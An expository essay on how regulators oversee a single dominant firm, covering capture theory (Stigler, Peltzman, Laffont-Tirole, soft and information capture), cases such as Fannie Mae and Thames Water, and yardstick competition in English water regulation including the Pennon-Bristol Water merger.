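# Regulating a single dominant firm: capture, delegation and regulator dependence

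## What changes when a regulator has only one firm to watch

When one firm does most of an industry's business, the regulator has to learn about it largely from the firm itself. From the 1990s, a small federal agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), regulated Fannie Mae, a company that buys home mortgages from American lenders so that they can lend again. According to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), the company's senior managers wanted the agency to rely on them so heavily for information and expertise that Fannie Mae would in effect regulate itself.

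A regulator is a public body that sets rules for firms and enforces them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a typical safety regulator. According to the NRC's *How We Regulate*, the commission writes the requirements for nuclear operators, licenses and inspects each plant, and imposes sanctions on operators that break the rules. It also studies accident reports, looks for faults that affect more than one plant, and obtains independent reviews to support its decisions. A price regulator does similar work, deciding how much a firm may charge and checking the firm's costs and service.

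Industries come to have one dominant firm in several ways. A second set of water mains under the same streets would cost about as much as the first and serve nobody new, so it is cheapest to have one company per area (economists call this a natural monopoly). Airliners cost so much to develop that the world market supports very few makers. Some laboratories are one of a kind because many countries pooled their money to build them. Governments also create some dominant firms on purpose. Congress gave Fannie Mae and the smaller, similar Freddie Mac privileges that ordinary companies lack, including a conditional line of credit at the Treasury, according to *Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

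### Capture, dependence and delegation

Regulatory capture means that a firm, by its own action, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), whose *Preventing Regulatory Capture* requires that the shift come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On their account, a rule that suits an industry does not prove capture, because officials may have adopted it through drift or error, or it may also serve the public. They concede that this strict test will miss some real cases, but they think observers far more often see capture where nobody has shown it. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the firm's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the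 regulation or replaced the agency and its policy outright.

The law-journal article *Regulatory Capture* locates capture in the regulator's attitude rather than the firm's conduct. In its account, a captured official gives way because of who is making the argument, regardless of its merits, and can become captured without anyone pressing for it. This resembles cultural capture, in which shared identity, status and contact lead regulators to see matters as the firm does.

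A regulator is dependent when it cannot do its work without information, expertise or cooperation that only the firm can give. Delegation is an arrangement, usually lawful and public, in which the regulator authorises the firm's own employees to carry out checks or approvals on its behalf.

A regulator can depend on a firm without being captured by it or delegating checks to it. Suppose an island has one ferry company, and a harbour office decides how many passengers the ferry may carry in rough weather. The office's inspectors do every check themselves, so it delegates nothing. But it depends on the company for stress readings from the hull, which only the company has and without which nobody can work out a safe limit. The company hands the readings over honestly, and the office, which the company has not captured, sets a limit that costs the company a tenth of its fares.

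A regulator can delegate work to a firm without depending on it or being captured by it. For example, an office that regulates a ferry might have its own instruments on the hull and engineers who can read them, but let the crew do the monthly lifeboat checks to save trips. The office repeats some of these checks unannounced and could take them all back within a week.

The company can still capture the office if the office keeps its own instruments and engineers and does all the checks itself, including those on the lifeboats. For example, the company could promise the chief inspector a seat on its board after retirement, and the chief inspector could then stop enforcing the passenger limit. The office would still know exactly how dangerous the ferry is and would need nothing from the company.

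In practice, one condition tends to lead to another. After a crew has done the lifeboat checks for twenty years, the office may find that none of its own staff still knows how to do them, so delegation has produced dependence. Dependence can then lead to capture, because a company that knows the office needs its readings to set a limit can withhold them until the office raises the limit. According to OFHEO, Fannie Mae's managers similarly wanted a dependent agency so that they could be free of its control.

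Regulators also fail for reasons other than capture. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary on the 2011 Fukushima accident, lists a lack of resources as one kind of failure and mismanagement with poor technical expertise as another. A single-firm regulator can suffer from either.

### What the regulator loses

An agency that oversees only one firm lacks four things that agencies overseeing many firms usually have: comparison with other firms, outside experts, rivals who contest the firm's claims, and a believable threat to close the firm down.

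A firm nearly always knows more than its regulator about its costs, designs and risks. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and the easiest way to reduce it is to compare the firm with others. If nine water companies mend a burst main for one sum and a tenth asks for double, the regulator can ask why without knowing much about pipes. Safety regulators also use this method. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns of a cracked component at one reactor, it can ask whether the others have the same crack. A regulator with only one firm must find its comparator (another firm, site or period whose results show what is achievable) abroad or in the firm's own past, and the firm can always answer that its circumstances are different.

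Pay explains only part of the shortage of experts. In 1996 OFHEO had 72 full-time posts and a budget of $15 million to oversee two companies with $525 billion of balance-sheet assets. Its officials told GAO that few people had the skills they needed, and that they had to compete for those people with private firms and other financial regulators. In an industry of many firms, an agency can hire from one to inspect another. Where there is only one firm, most of the people who have handled the technology work there, used to work there or hope to, and the agency cannot increase their number just by paying more.

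Competitors help a regulator because they know enough to contradict one another's claims. When a company tells its regulator that a safeguard is unworkable, a competitor that already uses it can correct the claim and has a commercial reason to do so. GAO relied on this effect when it urged Congress to put Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks (twelve regional banks that lend to mortgage lenders) under one regulator. Their interests differed somewhat, and GAO expected a "healthy tension" among them to help protect the regulator from capture. The same argument has since appeared in debates about artificial intelligence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. One drawback it identifies is that fewer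 organisations would have both the technical skill to notice malpractice and an incentive to expose it.

Groups other than competitors can sometimes contradict what a firm tells its regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, suggest that flour millers may be the best-informed critics of a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high, and trade unions the natural critics of a lax factory inspector. They propose giving such a group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue as the regulator. They acknowledge that this fails where the group has no power base and no information of its own. Households that buy water from the only supplier are in a weaker position than millers who buy wheat in bulk.

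The regulator can still threaten to close the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite picture good enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, prosecution and licence suspension to permanent revocation at the top. They argue that the more severe the final sanction, the more matters are settled by persuasion, provided that the firm believes the regulator will escalate. An agency whose only real sanction is revoking a licence often cannot use it, because the penalty is out of proportion to all but the most extraordinary offences. Revocation is even harder to use against the sole supplier of something people need, because it would also hurt the firm's customers.

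English water law threatens a failing company's owners without interrupting the service. Under special administration, as the UK Government's *Committee Fact Sheet SAR* explains, ministers ask a court to appoint an administrator, who runs the company until it recovers or passes to new owners. The company must be insolvent or in very serious breach of its duties. Even this threat is hard to carry out. Thames Water, which supplies London, broke the terms of its licence in 2024 when it lost its investment-grade credit ratings, but the water regulator, Ofwat, chose at the time not to use its enforcement powers. Douglas (2026), writing for the campaign group Good Law Project, criticises that decision in *Thames Water*. The economist Dieter Helm argues in *The end(less) game for Thames Water* that nobody in authority wanted special administration, because ministers feared that their own party would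 press on to full nationalisation and Ofwat feared losing control and having its record exposed. Douglas and Helm are both critics with a case to make, but one would expect the same reluctance from any government with a single supplier and no replacement ready.

Bank regulators could put an insolvent bank into receivership and wind it up, but OFHEO had legal authority only to place Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac in conservatorship, as the head of GAO told the Senate (Walker (2005), in *Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises*). Wall Street generally assumed that the government would rescue either company in an emergency.

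It is harder to establish how agencies with few firms behave in practice. The most useful evidence is an older study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss at length. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, if those companies belonged to one industry, if the same inspectors kept returning to the same companies, and if many of the inspectors had come from the industry. A regulator with a single firm is likely to meet all four conditions. Its reluctance to prosecute may reflect capture, because repeated dealings make it easier for a firm to win over its inspectors. It may also reflect honest cooperation, which repeated dealings make worthwhile because each side expects to meet the other again and has something to lose by cheating. The study had no adequate measure of how well the agencies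 achieved their goals, so its results don't show whether an agency that seldom prosecuted had given up or rarely needed to go to court.

### The case for a single firm

Reiss (2012) defends the cooperative reading, arguing that a close relationship between regulator and industry can serve the public, and that whether it does is an empirical question that accusations of capture don't settle. A regulator with only one firm can more easily maintain such a relationship. The NRC, with a staff of about 3,000, stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. An agency with one site could put most of its staff there. It could also write rules to fit one design instead of wording them loosely enough to cover thirty.

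Closeness also gives a regulator information that no reporting rule would extract. Braithwaite spent long periods watching nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States, and found that staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every visit. Coal-mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. Inspectors heard more of this when they came as friendly persuaders than when they came as policemen. Agencies commonly rotate inspectors among sites and regions to limit the risks of friendliness, but they lose some of this trust when they do. A regulator with only one firm to watch can rotate inspectors between that firm's departments, but not to another firm.

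Public attention is also easier to focus on a single firm. In an industry of forty firms, legislators and journalists have to choose which ones to scrutinize, and each firm can blame the others. With one firm, it is clear who is responsible and which agency should have acted. This probably helps most after something has gone wrong, but in quieter years a firm that large can also have allies in the legislature.

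A single firm also cannot argue, as competing firms can, that delay will hand the market to a less careful competitor. That argument is sometimes right. Forethought lists reduced racing among Western developers as a benefit of a single AI project, but notes that teams inside the project could still race one another, that the project might keep racing China, and that regulation could slow several competing developers without a merger. Competition can also reward safety if customers can tell which product is safer.

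### How close the real cases come

Few of the regulators whose records are relevant to these arguments have faced a pure monopoly. Britain's main rail network comes close, since one owner has almost all the track. So do two international laboratories with no close equivalents, CERN on the Franco-Swiss border and the ITER fusion project in southern France. Each English water company is the sole supplier in its own area, but Ofwat can compare several companies, which other monopoly regulators cannot do. Bank supervisors oversee many banks, but an examiner posted for years to one very large bank works in something like a single-firm setting.

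Competition between Boeing and Airbus helps the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) less than it helps airlines, because European authorities take the lead in certifying Airbus designs. For large airliners designed in the United States, the FAA deals with one company and has one main pool of engineers to hire from.

According to OFHEO, which regulated both companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together owned or guaranteed $4.0 trillion of mortgages by late 2006, 40 percent of the American total. They competed for mortgages, but they had the same kind of charter, and neither stood to gain from stricter regulation. GAO hoped that adding the Home Loan Banks, whose business was different, would create a healthy tension, which suggests that two firms of the same kind were not enough to create it.

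Having more than one firm to watch helps a regulator little if they all have the same things to hide. Japan had about a dozen nuclear utilities, but its regulator still left much of the risk assessment to the plants' operators. In 2007, seven of twelve utilities admitted that they had falsified safety records in the past, according to Brookings.

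## The economic theory of capture with one regulated firm

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early general account of why regulators end up siding with the firms they oversee. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a life cycle of American regulatory commissions. A scandal or crisis leads reformers to demand an agency, and after a long fight the legislature creates one. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms have better lawyers. After some years the public loses interest, the agency deals with almost nobody but the industry, and its officials come to think of themselves as managers rather than policemen. In old age the agency mainly protects the existing firms, and its budget and reputation decline until another scandal starts the cycle again.

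Bernstein's pattern does not explain why firms stay attentive after everyone else loses interest. In the 1970s, economists proposed an explanation based on how much each side stands to gain.

### Concentrated and dispersed interests

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. Stigler concluded that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests. Most later writers on capture start from this article, though it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

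Consumers lose this contest because each has little at stake. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, or roughly $25 a person. Few voters would study oil policy to save $25, but refiners would work hard to keep the quotas. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries faces determined opposition from all ten, and cannot win office on the votes of people whom each favour harms only slightly.

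Firms within an industry also have trouble acting together. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains that Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose ten firms would each gain 4 from a higher price, and lobbying for it costs 10. The industry as a whole would gain 40, but no firm will spend 10 to gain 4, and each hopes that the others will pay. A single firm that would gain all 40 would spend the 10 without having to persuade anyone else. Stigler expected more concentrated industries to invest more in lobbying, but called this only a plausible conjecture, because economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

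A single firm also has no competitors lobbying against it, so any organised opposition has to come from its customers or from firms that make substitutes. Stigler's best evidence concerns substitutes. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which farmers wanted to use and railroads wanted to restrict. Trucks threatened railroads mainly on short journeys. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

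Stigler also tested the theory on occupational licensing, expecting larger and more urban occupations to win licences earlier. This test was less successful, since more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. Stigler did find that states with many livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license vets. Vets' customers there, livestock farmers, are a well-defined group with a reason to resist higher fees. By the same logic, a monopoly that sells to a few large factories should meet more resistance than one that sells to a million households.

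Stigler also predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. For example, oil refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, half of what the oil import quotas cost the public, but they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to refining. A firm that nobody can challenge, such as a water company, therefore gains little from entry barriers and should ask for a higher price. A leading firm that rivals could overtake should ask for rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

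Such rules can look like strict regulation, and may do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather leave most problems to courts applying general law, although courts also depend on others for information about the technology.

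Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why regulated monopolies don't charge whatever they like. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) replaced the industry's purchase of regulation with a regulator who seeks political support from both the firm and consumers. Higher profits win support from the firm, but higher prices lose support among consumers, so the regulator raises the price only until the next increase would lose as much support as it gained.

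This regulator always sets the price below the monopoly price. Suppose a ferry company spends 20 per passenger and earns the most at a fare of 60, carrying 40 people for a profit of 1,600. At a fare of 55, it carries 45 people and makes 1,575. The cut costs the company only 25 but saves the original 40 passengers 200 in total. Near the most profitable fare, a small cut costs the firm very little, so a regulator who cares at all about passengers' votes will make it.

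Peltzman's result depends on voters noticing what they lose. A household can read the price of water on its bill, but can't see how thick a reactor's containment wall is. A regulator seeking political support might therefore be fairly tough on a single firm's prices and much softer on its safety, at least until an accident.

### The profit from knowing more

In Stigler's and Peltzman's models everyone knows the firm's costs, but Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a regulator who does not know them. The regulator wants to maximise a weighted sum of the firm's profit and consumers' surplus (what a service is worth to its users minus what they pay for it). The firm reports its costs, and the regulator uses the report to set the price and any subsidy, but a low-cost firm can claim to have high costs.

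Suppose that supplying a region with water for a year costs a company either 60 or 100, and only the company knows which. A high-cost company could not operate at a price of 60, so a regulator who needs the water in either case must pay 100. A low-cost company then keeps 40. This 40 is an information rent, the extra profit a firm keeps because the regulator cannot observe its costs. Even an honest and competent regulator would have to pay it.

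A regulator can reduce the rent by buying less from a firm that reports high costs, because a low-cost firm then gains less by pretending to have high costs. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, restate the standard formula for a regulator who gives no weight to profit. If the firm is equally likely to have high or low costs, the regulator should treat each unit from a high-cost firm as if it cost 140 instead of 100. The extra 40 is the rent that the unit would give a low-cost firm. Customers of a high-cost firm therefore go without some units that are worth, say, 120 to them and cost 100 to make.

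Baron and Myerson's regulator can pay subsidies, which many real regulators cannot. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, rule out subsidies and find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. Depending on the conditions, the cap should either be high enough for every firm to operate, like the price of 100 in the water example, or lower, so that firms with the highest costs drop out.

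The regulator in the original model also knows the odds of each possible cost level. An agency that oversees one company has no similar firms from which to estimate them, so assuming equal odds would be a guess. Guo and Shmaya (2025) avoid this assumption by looking for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's costs turn out to be. Where similar firms exist elsewhere, the regulator can also reduce the rent directly through yardstick competition, which means setting the monopoly's price from those firms' results.

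### When the agency can keep quiet

Legislatures rarely regulate a monopoly themselves. They create an agency to study the firm and rely on the agency's findings. Laffont and Tirole modelled this arrangement in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991) with three parties: a firm, an agency and Congress. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and tell Congress it found nothing. Because an honest search also fails sometimes, Congress cannot tell whether the agency is lying.

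In the water example, suppose that when costs are low, the agency finds proof of this half the time. If it reports the proof, the legislature lowers the price from 100 to 60. The company would lose 40, so it would spend up to 40 to keep the official quiet. Laffont and Tirole mention bribes but regard other inducements as more common: hopes of a future job, friendships, an industry's restraint in criticising the agency, and contributions to politicians with influence over the agency.

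Favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, an official would rather have cash than expensive dinners, and many officials dislike betraying the public. Suppose a favour that costs the company 1 is worth 0.5 to the official. The company can then make silence worth at most 20 to the official, so the legislature must pay at least 20 for proof of low costs. (At exactly 20 the official is indifferent, and the model assumes honesty.)

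This reward is worth paying because each report of low costs saves the public 40 on the price and costs 20 in reward, leaving the public 20 better off. The legislature can outbid the company for half the sum at stake, because the official receives only half the value of any favour from the company. The table shows what the public pays under different arrangements, excluding the agency's ordinary running costs.

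| Arrangement | High cost (chance 1/2) | Low cost, no proof (1/4) | Low cost, proof found (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Official whom nobody can influence | 100 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Official open to favours, no reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Official open to favours, reward of 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Company hands back a quarter of its gain, reward of 15 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 91.25 |

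The last row shows the other remedy, lowering the firm's stake. If the company must return a quarter of whatever it saves below 100, a low-cost company gains 30 instead of 40. Its favours are then worth at most 15 to the official, so a reward of 15 is enough. The public pays both a lower price and a smaller reward.

However, a company that keeps only three quarters of its savings has less reason to save, and the public will pay for some of the resulting waste. Handing back a quarter would lower the average payment by 2.5, from 90 to 87.5, if nobody can influence the official, and by 3.75, from 95 to 91.25, if the official is open to favours. The legislature should therefore accept more waste when it fears a private deal. Laffont and Tirole prove more generally that the threat of capture should push the legislature towards contracts that refund more of what the firm spends, even though such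 contracts weaken the incentive to be efficient.

If the legislature chooses its rewards and rules well, the firm and the agency exchange no favours. The losses from potential capture then come from the rules, which reward officials and weaken the firm's incentives. Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture only the tip of the iceberg. An investigator who finds no bribes at such an agency could wrongly conclude that the threat of capture had no effect.

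Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants only to maximise social welfare, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. If the firm can influence the legislature, it can have officials' reward for reporting evidence abolished. The model also depends on officials being unable to forge evidence. Accounts can prove what a pump cost, but whether a reactor is safe enough is partly a judgement. If a safety agency paid inspectors for each hazard they reported, some would report hazards that weren't there. Agencies seldom pay bonuses of this kind, and Congress more often relies on budgets, investigations and the threat of reorganising the agency.

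The model already has only one firm, or an industry that acts as one, but its numbers can illustrate the effect of losing other firms. Without other firms for comparison, the agency will probably find proof less often. If it finds proof a quarter of the time instead of half, the average payment with a reward of 20 rises from 95 to 97.5. Favours may also be worth more to an official when one firm offers most of the good jobs in the field. If a favour that costs the company 1 is worth 0.9 to the official, the reward must rise to 36 and the average payment to 99. An agency that cost more than 1 to run would then not be worth having for this purpose.

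*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm that deals repeatedly with regulators may prefer promising them future jobs to bribing them. Everyone can see whom the firm hires, so it can build a reputation for rewarding lenient officials, which it cannot do with secret payments. In the model, deciding whether an official may take a job with the firm based on what the official reported usually works better than banning all such jobs.

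The legislature can also offer the company 60 and refuse to pay more. A high-cost company then closes, a low-cost company earns no rent, and the agency has nothing worth hiding. Suppose the service is worth 125 to the public. If nobody can influence the official, paying 90 on average leaves the public 35 better off. Offering only 60 leaves it 32.5 better off on average, because half the time there is no service. If the legislature has to pay for honesty, the 35 falls to 30, and offering only 60 becomes the better policy. But if the service is worth 1,000, as a region's water might be, refusing to pay more than 60 would risk losing far more than it could save. The legislature therefore cannot use Laffont and Tirole's remedy of last resort in industries where it has no other supplier.

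Bringing in a group that opposes the firm may not help. Laffont and Tirole consider a plant whose pollution rises with its output. A Congress that doesn't know the plant's costs buys less from it, which reduces pollution, so environmentalists and the firm can both gain when the agency keeps quiet about those costs. If Congress cannot do without the plant, a better-organised environmental group increases the firm's rent. But environmentalists who want a cheap way to clean up a fixed level of output gain when Congress learns the true cost of the equipment, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide it.

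This qualifies Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to give outside groups a seat in negotiations. A group helps if it brings information that the agency lacks or would rather hide. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole therefore treat public hearings as a chance for watchdog groups to challenge an agency that has sided with the industry.

### Influence without favours

An official who wants nothing from the firm can still approve whatever it proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is about superiors and subordinates inside organisations, such as boards and managers, but the distinction also fits a regulator who has to approve a firm's designs.

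In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, it chooses the project it prefers. Otherwise, it does best to approve the subordinate's favourite, because it knows that some projects would be disastrous and that the favourite is better than a blind choice. Suppose a regulator has the legal right to decide every case but manages to assess the options independently in 20 percent of them, while the firm does so in 90 percent. If their successes are unrelated, the regulator's preference decides 20 percent of cases and the firm's decides 72 percent. In the other 8 percent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

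Approving the firm's choice is rational only if the two sides' aims overlap enough. Aircraft makers and safety regulators both want to avoid crashes, so a regulator who can't judge a design has some reason to trust the maker. Where the firm gains from a risk that others bear, refusing approval would be safer, but a regulator with no other supplier may find refusal too damaging. The firm's real authority can then extend even to decisions where its interests differ sharply from the public's.

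Having one firm to watch also has an advantage. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the reasons superiors lose control, and an agency that can put most of its staff on one firm is less likely to be overloaded. Whether it gains more real authority depends on whether the time saved outweighs the loss of comparisons and outside experts. But a regulator who checks everything may learn less from the firm, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects and sometimes share less of what they know.

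Agrell and Gautier explain why a regulator might use the firm's information when it could collect its own. In their model, the government pays an agency to study a firm's costs, but can check only that the agency has delivered a study, not who wrote it or how accurate it is. The firm offers the agency a free study that is less accurate than the agency's own would be. If the agency passes it on, it saves the expense of doing the research, and the firm keeps a larger information rent because the government knows less about its costs. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture. It involves no promises between the firm and the agency, and no payment for an investigator to trace.

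The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, is an example of a regulator that relied heavily on standards and estimates from industry. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered roughly doubled, from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. For OSHA's 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, industry consultants predicted compliance costs of $1 billion. Actual costs were between $228 million and $278 million. The overestimate suited firms that wanted a weaker rule, but the error alone does not prove that anyone slanted the forecast.

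In the model, the firm supplies a useful study only because the agency could otherwise produce a better one. If the agency couldn't learn anything on its own, the firm would do better to withhold its information. The more accurate the agency's own study would be, the more accurate the firm must make its study to keep the government from paying for independent research. Agrell and Gautier therefore argue that an agency needs real expertise even if it mostly uses the firm's figures. They also accept that a government may sensibly tolerate soft capture when the firm's study is nearly as good as the agency's and independent work is expensive.

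In soft capture, unlike dependence, the agency could do the research but chooses not to. Like delegation, soft capture can lead to dependence if the agency loses the people who knew how to do the work. The model implies that the firm's information would then get worse. The danger also exists in industries with many firms. Sweden had 180 electricity distributors when its regulator adopted service rules written by their trade association in 2001. Parliament demanded independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal kept the structure and amounts of the association's version. When there are many firms, though, one may publish a rival study. The model rules this out by assuming that the agency is the government's only source of information, which fits a single-firm industry better than most.

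A firm can also overwhelm an agency with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that American administrative law does nothing to limit what participants submit, and so encourages them to provide too much. The firm's lawyers and engineers can send thousands of pages of technical detail that the agency has to deal with. As the record grows, fewer outsiders can follow it, until only well-informed insiders still take part. Wagner calls their resulting control over decisions information capture. Wagner's firm can disclose everything and still gain, because nobody else has the staff to read it, whereas the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model wants a fact kept secret.

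Evidence from AI policy so far gives this theory little support. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. Under information capture, businesses would be expected to supply the most technical evidence. For comments of the same length, however, business commenters cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

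The method counts citations, so it would miss a company that sent large amounts of its own test data without citing anyone. It also covers only public comments, to which anyone can reply. The information that one dominant firm gives its regulator in private meetings and confidential filings is harder for outsiders to challenge.

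## Comparing firms with one another: English water and the British rail network

A regulator that cannot see a monopoly's true costs may still be able to see what the same work costs elsewhere. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed tying each firm's price to the costs of other, identical firms. Regulators had usually let a monopoly recover its own costs plus a fair profit, which gave it little reason to economise because a saving would soon lower its price.

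### How yardstick competition works

Suppose N companies each supply water to a different region. Company i spends c_i per household, and the regulator sets its price, p_i, at the average cost of all the other companies:

p_i = (sum of c_j for every j other than i) / (N − 1)

With five companies whose costs are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the rule gives these results.

| Company | Own cost | Price (average cost of the other four) | Gain or loss |
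|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 102.50 | +12.50 |
| B | 95 | 101.25 | +6.25 |
| C | 100 | 100.00 | 0 |
| D | 105 | 98.75 | −6.25 |
| E | 110 | 97.50 | −12.50 |

If A cuts its cost from 90 to 85, its price stays at 102.50 and its gain rises to 17.50. The other four prices each fall by 1.25, so customers elsewhere save 5 in total, at the expense of the four companies that have not yet improved. A also has an incentive to choose only projects that save more than they cost. It will adopt a repair programme that costs 3 per household and saves 5, and reject one that costs 6 and saves 5. The rule also removes the information rent, because A's own figures never affect its price, so it gains nothing by claiming high costs.

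This depends on the companies being comparable. If E spends 110 because it pumps water over hills, it loses money at a price of 97.50 because of its geography. Shleifer extends the rule to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, uses a very similar scheme, paying hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis. A water regulator could likewise estimate how much hills add to costs and adjust each company's price, but it would need data from several companies in hilly areas and several in flat ones. If E is the only company with hills, the regulator can't tell from the figures how much of its extra cost comes from pumping and how much from waste.

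Shleifer also assumed that the regulator would ignore companies' complaints and let a company that stayed inefficient go bankrupt. Few governments would let a water supplier go bankrupt.

A third assumption is that the companies do not collude. This is hardest to rely on when there are only two, since each company's price is then the other's reported cost. If both can supply water for 90 per household but report 110, each earns 20 per household. Neither loses anything by helping the other, because its own report does not affect its own price. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that face such a scheme year after year. They found collusion harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth, which gives each firm a reason to break the agreement. Collusion is also harder with more companies.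 Among sixteen, one that overstates its cost by 20 raises each of the others' prices by only 1.33, so nearly all of them would have to take part and keep quiet to make the fraud worthwhile.

With only one company, there are no other firms' costs to average, and the formula divides zero by zero. The regulator can use the company's own past costs instead, but this penalises improvement. Suppose a programme costs 15 once and saves 10 every year. If the regulator resets the price annually to last year's cost, the company keeps the saving for only one year and ends up 5 worse off, so it turns down a programme that would pay for itself in eighteen months. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* explains that a firm is reluctant to reveal low costs if it expects the regulator to tighten its terms in response.

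Fixing the price for five years at a time weakens the ratchet effect. A company that adopts the programme in the first year then keeps 50. If it adopts the programme in the fifth year, it still keeps only 10, so it has a reason to wait for the next price period.

### Water companies in England and Wales

Every five years, Ofwat sets a limit on each company's revenue. It uses statistical models of all the companies' past spending to estimate the cost of running and maintaining a water system. The models allow for company size, customer density, terrain, and the complexity of treatment and pumping. Ofwat then bases the allowance on the better performers (the "upper quartile") rather than the average, which makes its test tougher than Shleifer's. For large new projects, it combines comparisons with assumptions about what particular investments should cost. It also compares companies on leakage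 and other measures of service, and rewards or penalises them for the results.

According to Ofwat, comparisons determine over 80 percent of companies' costs, which account for around 70 percent of the prices customers pay. In 2021 it had sixteen independent companies to compare, more than most British price regulators have. Ten of them also treated sewage. Ofwat thought foreign companies were a poor substitute because their geography, scale and legal obligations were too different.

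A merger between two water companies therefore harms people who are customers of neither. Ordinary merger law would not cover this harm, because households cannot choose their water supplier, so the merging companies never competed for them. The Water Industry Act 1991 sets a separate test, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies. The CMA must open a full investigation if the merger may weaken Ofwat's ability to compare companies, unless one of the merging companies is very small or the merger's benefits to customers outweigh the loss.

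In June 2021 Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought Bristol Water, which supplied 1.2 million people. Ofwat objected that its cost models would become less precise, because it would have less variation in population density from which to estimate how density affects costs. Some companies would then receive too little money and others too much, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. As with the hilly company, a regulator that loses one comparator may also lose its evidence about a whole type of region.

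Pennon's consultants, Oxera, argued that customers would gain, because without Bristol as a separate company the models would produce a lower total allowance for the industry. Ofwat replied that Oxera's method would tend to show a gain whenever an underperforming company was removed. In the five-company example, dropping E lowers the average cost from 100 to 97.50, although no company has become more efficient. Ofwat thought a lower allowance was no benefit if it was based on a worse estimate of what the work costs.

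The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* largely sided with Ofwat. It found that the merger would materially change some companies' estimated allowances and could distort the industry total. But it found only a limited effect on the statistical performance of the main cost models, mixed results on precision, and no likely harm to Ofwat's comparisons of service quality. Pennon also said that Ofwat could regulate effectively with far fewer companies, but the CMA did not find it credible that Ofwat could switch to another approach without substantially rethinking its methods.

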